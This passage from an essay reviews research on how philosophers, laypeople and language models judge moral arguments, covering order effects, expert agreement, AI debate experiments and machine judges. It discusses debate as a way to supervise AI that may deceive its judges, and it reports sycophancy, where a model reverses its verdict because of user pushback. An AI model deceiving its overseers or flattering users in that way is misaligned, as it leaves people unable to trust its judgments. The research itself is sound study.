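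Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by varying the order in which people read hypothetical moral scenarios. For example, someone who has just condemned pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar may be less willing to approve of diverting it towards one person than someone who reads about the diversion first. The scenarios concerned intended versus merely foreseen harm, acting versus failing to act, and moral luck (whether people deserve more blame when their actions happen to turn out badly).

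Presentation order affected professional philosophers about as much as the two comparison groups. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This second result is more worrying because philosophers are supposed to use principles to correct hasty reactions to cases, and a principle can't correct a reaction that has already influenced it.

Three years later, the same researchers tested some explanations that would have reflected better on philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, again used runaway-vehicle cases and added a version of a well-known problem about a deadly disease. In the original problem, 600 people are at risk, and readers choose between saving 200 of them for certain and taking a gamble. Other readers are told that 400 will die,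 which is the same outcome as saving 200. People are more willing to gamble when the options are described in terms of deaths.

Order and wording both substantially affected the philosophers' judgments, and philosophers were no less affected than academics from other fields. Some philosophers might have answered too fast, so the researchers made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the scenario and other ways to describe it. This didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who already knew the cases, or who considered themselves experts on them, were no less affected.

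These experiments vary the order of two cases or the wording of a problem, but not features of prose style such as confident tone or headings. The disease problem comes closer to testing a surface feature, because its wording changes while the outcomes stay the same. But participants chose what to do or judged an action. They didn't rate arguments. A philosopher could be swayed by "saved" and "die" and still notice that the prisoner argument skips a step.

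The results matter more for judging premises. An argument for forced drug trials on prisoners might first describe a quarantine, then military conscription, and then the trials. A reader who has accepted the first two cases may find it easier to accept that the state can override consent. The experiments did not test such a sequence inside an argument, but they give no reason to expect philosophers to resist it better than other academics would.

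### How defenders of philosophical expertise can reply

Some philosophers argue that their training protects them from the biases found in ordinary people's judgments of hypothetical cases, a view known as the expertise defence. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence requires philosophers' moral intuitions to differ from other people's and to be less influenced by irrelevant factors. A difference alone isn't enough, since philosophers could be biased in a different direction. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says later studies have confirmed that the order in which cases are presented affects philosophers' judgments.

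An earlier case can draw attention to a principle that applies to a later one, which might justify judging the later case differently. This defense is less convincing for the general principles, because the philosophers endorsed these after reading the scenarios. By then, those who had read the same scenarios in different orders had the same information, but their answers still differed.

A better reply is that these experiments tested the wrong skill. They asked for quick verdicts on cases, whereas philosophers mostly train to analyse arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results leave this possibility open. But two results already discussed suggest caution. In the study of syllogisms about abortion, participants with some training or experience in logic showed a larger bias towards their own side. They may have known how to check an argument but done so mainly when they disliked the conclusion.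 Being able to analyse an argument is also of limited use to philosophers if they are too easily led to accept its premises.

Philosophical training may teach people answers to particular cases rather than a general skill. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* reports a study in which Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel followed philosophy undergraduates and a comparison group for three and a half years. They concluded that the philosophy students' intuitions about well-known thought experiments differed because the students had learned the standard interpretations. If so, a philosopher may judge a famous dilemma as other philosophers do but have no special advantage with a new one written by a language model.

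### How far specialists agree with one another

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence. 52 of them compared the models' judgments with a reference, such as crowd workers' answers or experts' opinions. Only 33 required models to justify their verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues object to treating any reference as the correct answer, because reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions. Only ten of the evaluations tested whether a verdict fell within a reasonable range.

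Experts might still agree about the quality of an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. Dagstuhl-15512, a set of online debate texts that three specialists scored using Wachsmuth's scheme, gives only weak support for this. All three gave the same score to between 17% and 45% of the texts, depending on which of the scheme's eleven parts they were scoring. Three people picking among the three scores at random would agree on 11% of texts, and on more if they all favoured one score. The specialists were therefore responding to some of the same things, but another specialist could easily have scored many of the texts differently.

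A single expert's score is therefore a poor standard. If a reader disagrees with one expert about a text's local sufficiency (whether its premises together support the conclusion), the reader may have missed something, but the expert may just as easily have missed it, or the two may have required different levels of support. A score from 1 to 3 doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

Averaging several experts helps when their errors are independent. If the scores of any two experts have a correlation of r, the averages of two separate panels with k experts each should have a correlation of:

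k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose the scores of any two individual judges correlate at 0.3 (an invented figure). The average scores of two panels of three would then correlate at 0.56, and those of two panels of ten at 0.81. A large panel can therefore produce stable scores even when its members often disagree.

But stable scores aren't necessarily accurate. If all ten experts give longer arguments a little extra credit, averaging their scores removes individual quirks but not the shared preference for length. That preference also raises r, which makes the panel look more reliable. We can't tell from the experts' agreement whether the length bias that Wachsmuth and Werner reported in this expert-scored collection reflects such a preference or whether the longer texts deserved their scores.

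Long practice in judging texts might not remove such a bias either. Markers improve by finding out which of their marks were wrong, but for an essay on punishment the only available check may be another marker's opinion. If both markers like neat paragraphs and a firm conclusion, they will learn to agree by comparing marks, but not to notice a missing premise. They would get better feedback from practising on texts with planted flaws.

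### Philosophers' answers in front of lay judges

Professional philosophers took part in one experiment on machine moral reasoning, but they wrote responses rather than judging them. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked people and six language models to respond to short moral scenarios. Each respondent listed up to five morally relevant features, gave each a weight, explained why it mattered, recommended an action and named any further information that would help. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all long superseded.

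The raters were members of the public, 590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second. The 2025 version of *Discerning What Matters* reports that about 3% of them had a PhD in any subject. They compared two responses at a time and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. The questions called both authors "participants", which didn't reveal that some responses came from machines. The paper doesn't report whether raters found out another way.

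The first experiment used scenarios from published collections, which stated the moral problem plainly. In one, a reviewer with many followers receives a potentially harmful product and has to decide whether to criticise it publicly. None of the models did reliably worse than the lay respondents on any task. GPT-4o had the largest lead in identifying relevant features, and would win about 58% of comparisons with the lay response.

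The researchers wrote new scenarios for the second experiment, with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. In one, a man is served octopus at his grandmother's birthday dinner, a week after reading a book about how intelligent octopuses are. The scenario also describes the tablecloth, the candles and the cocktail glasses. This time, three models did reliably worse than lay respondents at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been slightly ahead of lay respondents in the first experiment, but here it would win only about 41% of comparisons with them.

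This reversal is some evidence that lay raters respond to more than fluency. The models presumably wrote about as fluently in both experiments, so raters who rewarded only fluency should have kept preferring the models' responses. The evidence isn't conclusive because the two experiments also used different raters and lay respondents. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the ratings, and suggest having a model rephrase the human responses so that the styles match.

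The second experiment also included responses from nine university philosophers with expertise in moral philosophy. Raters did not reliably prefer the philosophers' responses to the lay responses on any of the five tasks. The philosophers' largest lead was for reaching a clear conclusion, but it amounts to winning about 52% of comparisons and could easily be chance.

Kilov and colleagues take this as a sign that the laypeople reasoned about as well as the philosophers. But the raters may have been unable to recognise better reasoning. A distinction between letting someone die and killing them might look like hair-splitting to someone who has never needed it. The comparison also slightly favoured the lay group. The researchers used each group's best response to each scenario, and they had on average five or six lay responses to choose from but only three by philosophers.

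The raters agreed with one another only modestly. On average, 73% of those who judged the same pair on the same question chose the more popular response. The researchers call this good agreement, and it is clearly better than chance, but chance alone would give a figure above 50%. If eight people each toss a coin, the more common result accounts for 64% of the tosses on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

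The comparison with *The Ethicist* had too few expert judges to show whether ethicists judge better than laypeople, and it did not isolate style. A better test would have both groups rate the same unlabelled machine-written arguments, with good and flawed versions of each written in both plain and polished styles. Ethicists would be resisting the influence of polish if they marked down only the flawed versions, whatever the style, but would simply be stricter if they gave low marks to everything polished.

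### Teaching people to find the gap

Most readers of moral arguments aren't philosophers and won't become philosophers, so it matters whether a shorter course of training could help. One common exercise is to draw a diagram of an argument, with the premises in boxes and an arrow to the conclusion they support. For the prisoner argument, a student might produce this:

> [Prisoners owe society a debt] + [A creditor may collect a debt] + [?] → [Society may use prisoners in drug trials without their consent]

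The diagram leaves out headings, firm tone and repetition, so a conclusion that appears five times in an essay gets one box. The student also has to decide whether the first two boxes are enough to justify the arrow, a step that an ordinary reader can skip. Once the student writes "a creditor may collect by any means" in the empty box, the problem with the argument is obvious.

Diagramming an argument can go wrong at the start, when someone has to turn the prose into boxes. A student who likes the conclusion may fill an empty box with a more acceptable premise and think the author meant it, while one who dislikes the conclusion may choose the most extreme version. The diagram also shows only which moral premise needs defending, not whether it is true.

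There is some indirect evidence that asking specific questions exposes weaknesses that ordinary reading misses. In the 2002 paper on exam arguments, judges with a checklist found many faults in the weak arguments, while students without one hardly ever mentioned the planted flaws. The judges and students read different arguments, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference.

Väth and colleagues recommend teaching students to tell real explanations from empty ones, and they designed a classroom exercise to do this. But the students rated the explanations before the discussion, so the ratings don't show whether the lesson worked. To test such training, researchers would need to have students judge new arguments afterwards and compare their judgments with those of an untrained group. The test should include good arguments as well as flawed ones, because a course in finding fallacies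 could also teach students to see fallacies in good arguments.

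## How well can a person decide between two one-sided machine cases?

A reader who can't find the gap in an argument can ask a language model to argue against it. Someone wondering whether to tell their sister about her husband's gambling might ask for the best case for telling her and the best case for keeping quiet. Each text is a one-sided case, written to support an assigned conclusion. The reader becomes an adjudicator, someone who must decide between competing cases.

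In some experiments, people judged factual questions better after hearing two opposing advisers than after hearing one. No such experiment seems to exist for moral questions. Hearing both sides does little to keep people from being misled when the weaker case is much better written.

### One case heard alone

Some people change their moral judgments after reading a single machine-written case, but it is hard to tell how many of them the argument itself persuaded. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan about two trolley dilemmas. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person to save five, either by pulling a switch or by pushing a man off a footbridge. The experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a five-point case against it. Participants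 read the case aloud and rated the act again. The table shows how many moved from the "inappropriate" half of the scale to the "appropriate" half, or the reverse.

| Participants | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| All 130 | 32% | 37% |
| 56 aged 19 to 28 | 23% | 32% |
| 74 aged 65 to 83 | 39% | 41% |

The difference between the age groups was not statistically reliable. More importantly, nobody rated the dilemmas a second time without reading a counterargument. The scale has no midpoint, so a participant who wavered between 3 and 4 would count as having reversed their judgment. Reminding people of their answer and then showing them an objection may also have suggested to them that they should reconsider. The experiment had no human-written arguments for comparison either, as Tamura and colleagues acknowledge.

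People who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it, while general trust in AI made no detectable difference. The dilemmas have no agreed answer, so the reversals don't show that anyone was misled, and some people may have been right to change their minds.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a consistent moral outlook instead of a single verdict to argue against. One version argued from duties and rules, and the other from overall consequences. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one version and then judged each dilemma themselves. In half the dilemmas, harming someone produced the better overall result. In the other half it didn't, so the harm was wrong under both outlooks. The researchers compared each person's answers to the two kinds of dilemma so that they could score refusing harm on principle separately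 from weighing outcomes.

In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone and discussed them with a model a week later. Afterwards, the group with the duty-based model scored 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group on refusing harm. The group with the consequence-based model scored 0.98 higher on weighing outcomes. After two more weeks, these gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. The gaps are far larger than the effects of type colour or emotional wording described earlier, but these models supplied whole arguments in conversation, not just a style.

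A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group who answered without a model. Compared with that group, people who talked to the duty-based model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on refusing harm, and those who talked to the consequence-based model scored 0.67 higher on weighing outcomes. This is good evidence that the conversations caused the shift. Whether people "internalised" the outlook, as the researchers suggest, is less clear. New dilemmas would have tested this better, because the follow-up in the first experiment reused the 20 that participants had discussed, and some people may simply have remembered their verdicts.

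People may also test a case less when they think a machine is making it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments, conducted with Jung, in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's first opinion. Those who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, so they presumably saw little point in trying to change it.

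Salvi and colleagues also found that people moved further towards an opponent's view when they thought the opponent was AI, but the researchers only recorded people's guesses. Tomaino and Jung controlled what people believed, so their evidence about the belief's effect is stronger. However, when to exercise is a low-stakes question, and people might defend a moral conviction more strongly. The effect may also be weaker with a fixed text, because readers can't argue with its author, human or machine.

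*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that participants stayed partly anchored to their initial views even after repeated arguments from an AI.

### Adding the opposing case

If readers don't argue back, a second machine can do it for them. Researchers study this arrangement mainly as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their users. They hope that refuting a lie will be easier than telling one successfully, so the honest side will tend to win.

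In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported an early test in which reading a written argument for each of two answers did not help people with hard reading-comprehension questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let judges question the debaters over several rounds. The debates were over questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Debaters could support their claims with short quotations that the software marked as genuine. In the comparison condition, judges questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

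Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with one adviser. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debating team. When GPT-4 took their place, judges did no better with two debaters than with one adviser. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at deceiving judges or exposing deception.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) cite a study by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) in which human judges reached up to 88% accuracy on reading-comprehension questions. Rahman's team tested whether debate still helps people who hold strong opinions. They recruited 68 Americans, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that cloth masks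 block fewer particles than surgical ones. They gave an answer, spent three rounds with GPT-4o, and answered again. In some sessions, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. In others, one copy argued for a randomly chosen answer.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they heard both sides, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser. The final gap of about 10 points slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because judges in the debate sessions started out a little more accurate. Each person judged several claims, so the 448 sessions of each kind provide less information than 448 separate people would.

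Debate's lead over a single adviser was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics. The lead among sceptics could easily be due to chance. However, a direct test showed no reliable difference between the two leads, so the study doesn't show that debate works only for people who already trust the science.

The researchers also report accuracy separately for advisers who were right and wrong. Combining those results gives a clearer picture of what the second case does:

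| What the judges heard | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| One adviser, defending the right answer | 84% |
| One adviser, defending the wrong answer | 37% |
| Both sides | 70% |

Hearing the opposing case protects people from a misleading adviser, but it makes them less accurate when the lone adviser would have been right. On these figures, one adviser would beat a debate only if that adviser were right more than about 70% of the time. A chatbot that answers factual questions may well be that reliable. But there is no such assurance for a model that defends whichever moral conclusion the user assigns, so it is worth showing people the opposing case as well.

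Hearing both sides also made people's confidence more realistic. The Brier score measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did with one adviser.

### What changes without an answer key

The researchers could calculate these accuracy figures because they knew the answers. Whether a question has a known answer also affects what evidence debaters can use. In the story debates, an honest debater could quote a passage that contradicted the opponent, and in the COVID-19 debates, both sides could cite published sources. An advocate for telling your sister can use a bank statement to prove that the savings are gone, but no document will prove that her right to know outweighs her husband's plea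 for time. If an opponent denies that premise, the adjudicator has to decide whether to accept it.

The judges of the stories also began with almost no opinion. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Few people approach abortion or the punishment of criminals with so little opinion. The COVID-19 judges did have strong opinions, but about factual questions, where evidence could in principle prove them wrong.

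After each debate, Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer, so the judges could learn which kinds of argument had fooled them. A person judging moral cases never gets this feedback.

Researchers could still plant a flaw in one moral case and see whether adjudicators prefer the case without it. That would measure whether people can identify the better argument, but not whether they can reach the right conclusion, because a weak advocate may defend the right side badly. For example, an adjudicator might fairly say that the case for keeping quiet was better argued and still decide to tell the sister.

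### How style changes the odds of a good decision

A simple model shows when a second case protects the adjudicator and when it doesn't. All its numbers are invented. Suppose one case is better reasoned than the other by L units, and the adjudicator chooses whichever seems stronger. Three things can interfere. The adjudicator's impression of the difference contains random noise, with standard deviation n. The style of the two cases may differ randomly from one pair to the next, with standard deviation v. The weaker case may also have a constant style advantage, s. Then:

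chance of choosing the better case = Φ[(L − s) ÷ √(n² + v²)]

The function Φ turns a distance on a bell curve into a share, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. It reverses the function z used earlier for sensitivity. With L = 1 and n = 1, the results are:

| Style of the two cases | One adjudicator | Average impression of nine adjudicators |
|---|---|---|
| Matched (s = 0, v = 0) | 84% | over 99% |
| Random gaps as large as the noise (v = 1) | 76% | 83% |
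| Weaker case always ahead by 1.5 (s = 1.5) | 31% | 7% |

Random gaps lower one adjudicator's accuracy by only 8 points because they help the better case as often as the weaker one. A constant advantage for the weaker case is far more damaging because it exceeds the better case's lead in reasoning, so the adjudicator chooses the weaker case more than two times out of three. Adding eight more people with the same taste makes this worse, because averaging removes their individual noise and leaves the shared error.

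Reading both cases cancels only the effect of the style they share. If one model writes both in the same confident tone, the tone makes both more persuasive by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. This helps, because someone who reads only one confident case has no second case to offset its tone.

But the two cases may differ in style. A company defending its conduct might use a better model than its critic does. A single model might write more fluently for a position that appeared more often in its training data, or hedge when defending a conclusion that its developers discourage. The position itself can also affect the wording. "She has a right to know" sounds firm, while the case for waiting until Sunday needs words like "perhaps" and "for now". Nobody seems to have measured how large these differences are in moral cases.

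An advantage of 1.5 is probably extreme. In the French chatbot votes, an answer with one standard deviation more bold type than an otherwise equal answer would win about 53% of the time. In this model, that is an advantage of about 0.08 units, which would lower accuracy from 84% to 82%. The effect could be larger if several such features were combined or if the lead in reasoning were smaller.

Prior agreement enters the formula like a constant style advantage. If a reader's agreement with the weaker case's conclusion is worth 1.5 units, they also have only a 31% chance of choosing the better case. Reading both cases doesn't cancel this effect, because the reader agrees with only one conclusion.

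### Making the two cases more alike

If differences in style mislead adjudicators, one remedy is to reduce them before anyone reads the cases, but every way to do this can also remove part of an argument.

Equal length is the easiest to arrange. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters a turn and a lone adviser twice as many, so that judges could read the same amount in both conditions. That made the comparison fairer, but they didn't test whether judges do worse when the limits are unequal. The AI persuader lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to match human speed and length. That result indirectly supports equalizing length, but the restriction removed content as well as words.

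An upper limit makes more sense than a fixed length, because some cases take more words than others and a model that must write exactly 300 words will pad a short one. The case for telling the wife can be made in one sentence: "She has a right to know about her own money." The case for waiting may have to include the husband's promise to confess on Sunday, the fact that the accounts are now frozen, and the possibility that hearing it from him might save the marriage.

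Putting both cases into plain paragraphs, without headings or bold type, removes hardly any reasoning, but readers may take longer to find the conclusion. The benefit is probably also small, judging by the French votes. No experiment seems to have tested whether a common format helps people choose better between moral cases.

Neutral rewriting, in which a third model rewrites both cases in the same plain voice, could remove differences in confidence and emotion that a common format leaves in place. The evidence so far concerns whether rewriting preserves an argument, not whether it helps adjudicators. When Chen and colleagues' models added emotion to arguments, they usually kept the original reasoning. Removing emotion or hesitation may be riskier, because a model might also delete a relevant harm, drop a "probably" or fill a gap in the reasoning that the adjudicator was supposed to notice.

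Suppose neutral rewriting removes the weaker case's style advantage of 1.5 but also halves the stronger case's lead in reasoning, from 1 to 0.5. By the formula, accuracy rises from 31% to 69%. But if the styles already matched, the same rewriting would lower accuracy from 84% to 69%. Rewriting therefore makes sense only when the cases differ greatly in style, and the adjudicator should keep the originals to check what the rewriting removed.

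### Changing how the adjudicator reads

Other remedies leave the texts unchanged. If several people are judging, half of them can read the cases in the opposite order. This loses no content unless one case replies to the other, because then the order is part of the argument. Reversing the order is worth doing because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of scenarios affected even philosophers' moral judgments. But it only detects or balances order effects. Someone who always prefers the longer case will choose it in either position, so their choices will look consistent despite this bias.

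A person judging alone can read the two cases for the first time in only one order. They could write down a verdict, reread the cases in the opposite order a few days later, and treat a changed verdict as a sign that the decision is close. An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence of a clear decision than it seems, because they may just remember their first one.

Before rating anything, adjudicators can also write down the premises and conclusion of each inference in both cases, and why the premises support the conclusion. Like drawing an argument diagram, this makes a missing step harder to overlook. The evidence for both methods is indirect and comes from judges who used a checklist.

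Writing out inferences can also distort a case. An argument that adds up many small considerations may look weak when a reader forces it into a single chain. As with diagrams, readers may also fill gaps more generously for the side they like. It would help to write the missing premise for each side before asking which one is more acceptable.

In 2023, Chenglei Si and colleagues had a model explain to people both why a factual claim might be true and why it might be false. These contrasting explanations reduced people's reliance on the model when it was wrong, but did not make them significantly more accurate than people who used a search engine. Contrasting explanations can also make a hopeless position look respectable, because a model can write a tidy case for almost any conclusion. An adjudicator who sees two cases of equal length may assume that the question is evenly balanced.

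The mistakes in Michael and colleagues' experiment suggest another precaution, which is to ask for one more reply after changing one's mind. In 33% of the mistakes, the judge had ended the session after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. This figure would be more informative if we also knew what share of correct decisions ended the same way. Still, asking for another reply takes little time, and it partly makes up for people's tendency not to argue back with machines.

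### Handing the decision to a machine

A model could apply several of these remedies without getting tired. On factual claims, models have also done well as judges. When Rahman and colleagues replaced their human judges with GPT-4o, it was right in 69.8% of debates, about as often as people. Giving it the background and beliefs of the human participants raised its accuracy to 78.5%.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested machine judges on fifteen real appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. The appeals had no answer key, and the human judges had disagreed. They resemble moral disputes in that competent people reach opposite conclusions. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 machine judges (different models, or the same model with more or less reasoning) decided between pairs of arguments.

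Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so it should have won about half the time if the arguments made no difference. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairings, it won between 63% and just over 90%. The researchers warn in The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds* that parties with more powerful AI advocates would have a systematic advantage.

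A good judge should respond to better arguments, so these win rates alone are not evidence of error. To look for signs that the judges were responding to content, Suttle and Lillis had each of two advocates argue against a copy of itself, with one side receiving a summary of the arguments from the real case. The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, though only one difference was statistically reliable on its own. Content seems to have had some effect, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the stronger advocates' success came from style.

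Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Both graduates and the machine judges ranked GPT-5.1 highest. The machine judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The machine judges were apparently responding to something that the graduates didn't value. Because the graduates agreed so little with each other, it is hard to say which standard was better.

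The judges' clearest failure was that their verdicts could depend on the order of presentation. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The rate was 11% to 18% for the large commercial models. It was 58% for GPT-5-nano, a small model run with minimal reasoning, which is slightly more than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

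The same small model had seemed to be one of the least persuadable judges when it saw two cases. But when it saw only a case against its original verdict, it changed its answer in 82% of trials. It probably seemed independent before because it couldn't tell the two cases apart. A low persuadability score therefore doesn't by itself show that a machine judge has sound judgment.

How a user asks can matter too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a large reasoning allowance, departed from its original verdict in 11% of trials when it received only the facts and an opposing argument, and in 55% when the conversation also included its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy. If a user asks a chatbot for a verdict and then pastes in the other side's case, the chatbot may therefore reverse itself more because of the pushback than because of the argument. Putting both cases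 into a new conversation avoids this particular problem.

Newer models may be steadier. Running each pair in both orders would expose much of the instability, but it wouldn't reveal a consistent preference for one kind of case, and these preferences differ between models. Four versions of Qwen favoured the advocate who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. A person who lets a machine decide may therefore influence the verdict through their choice of model.
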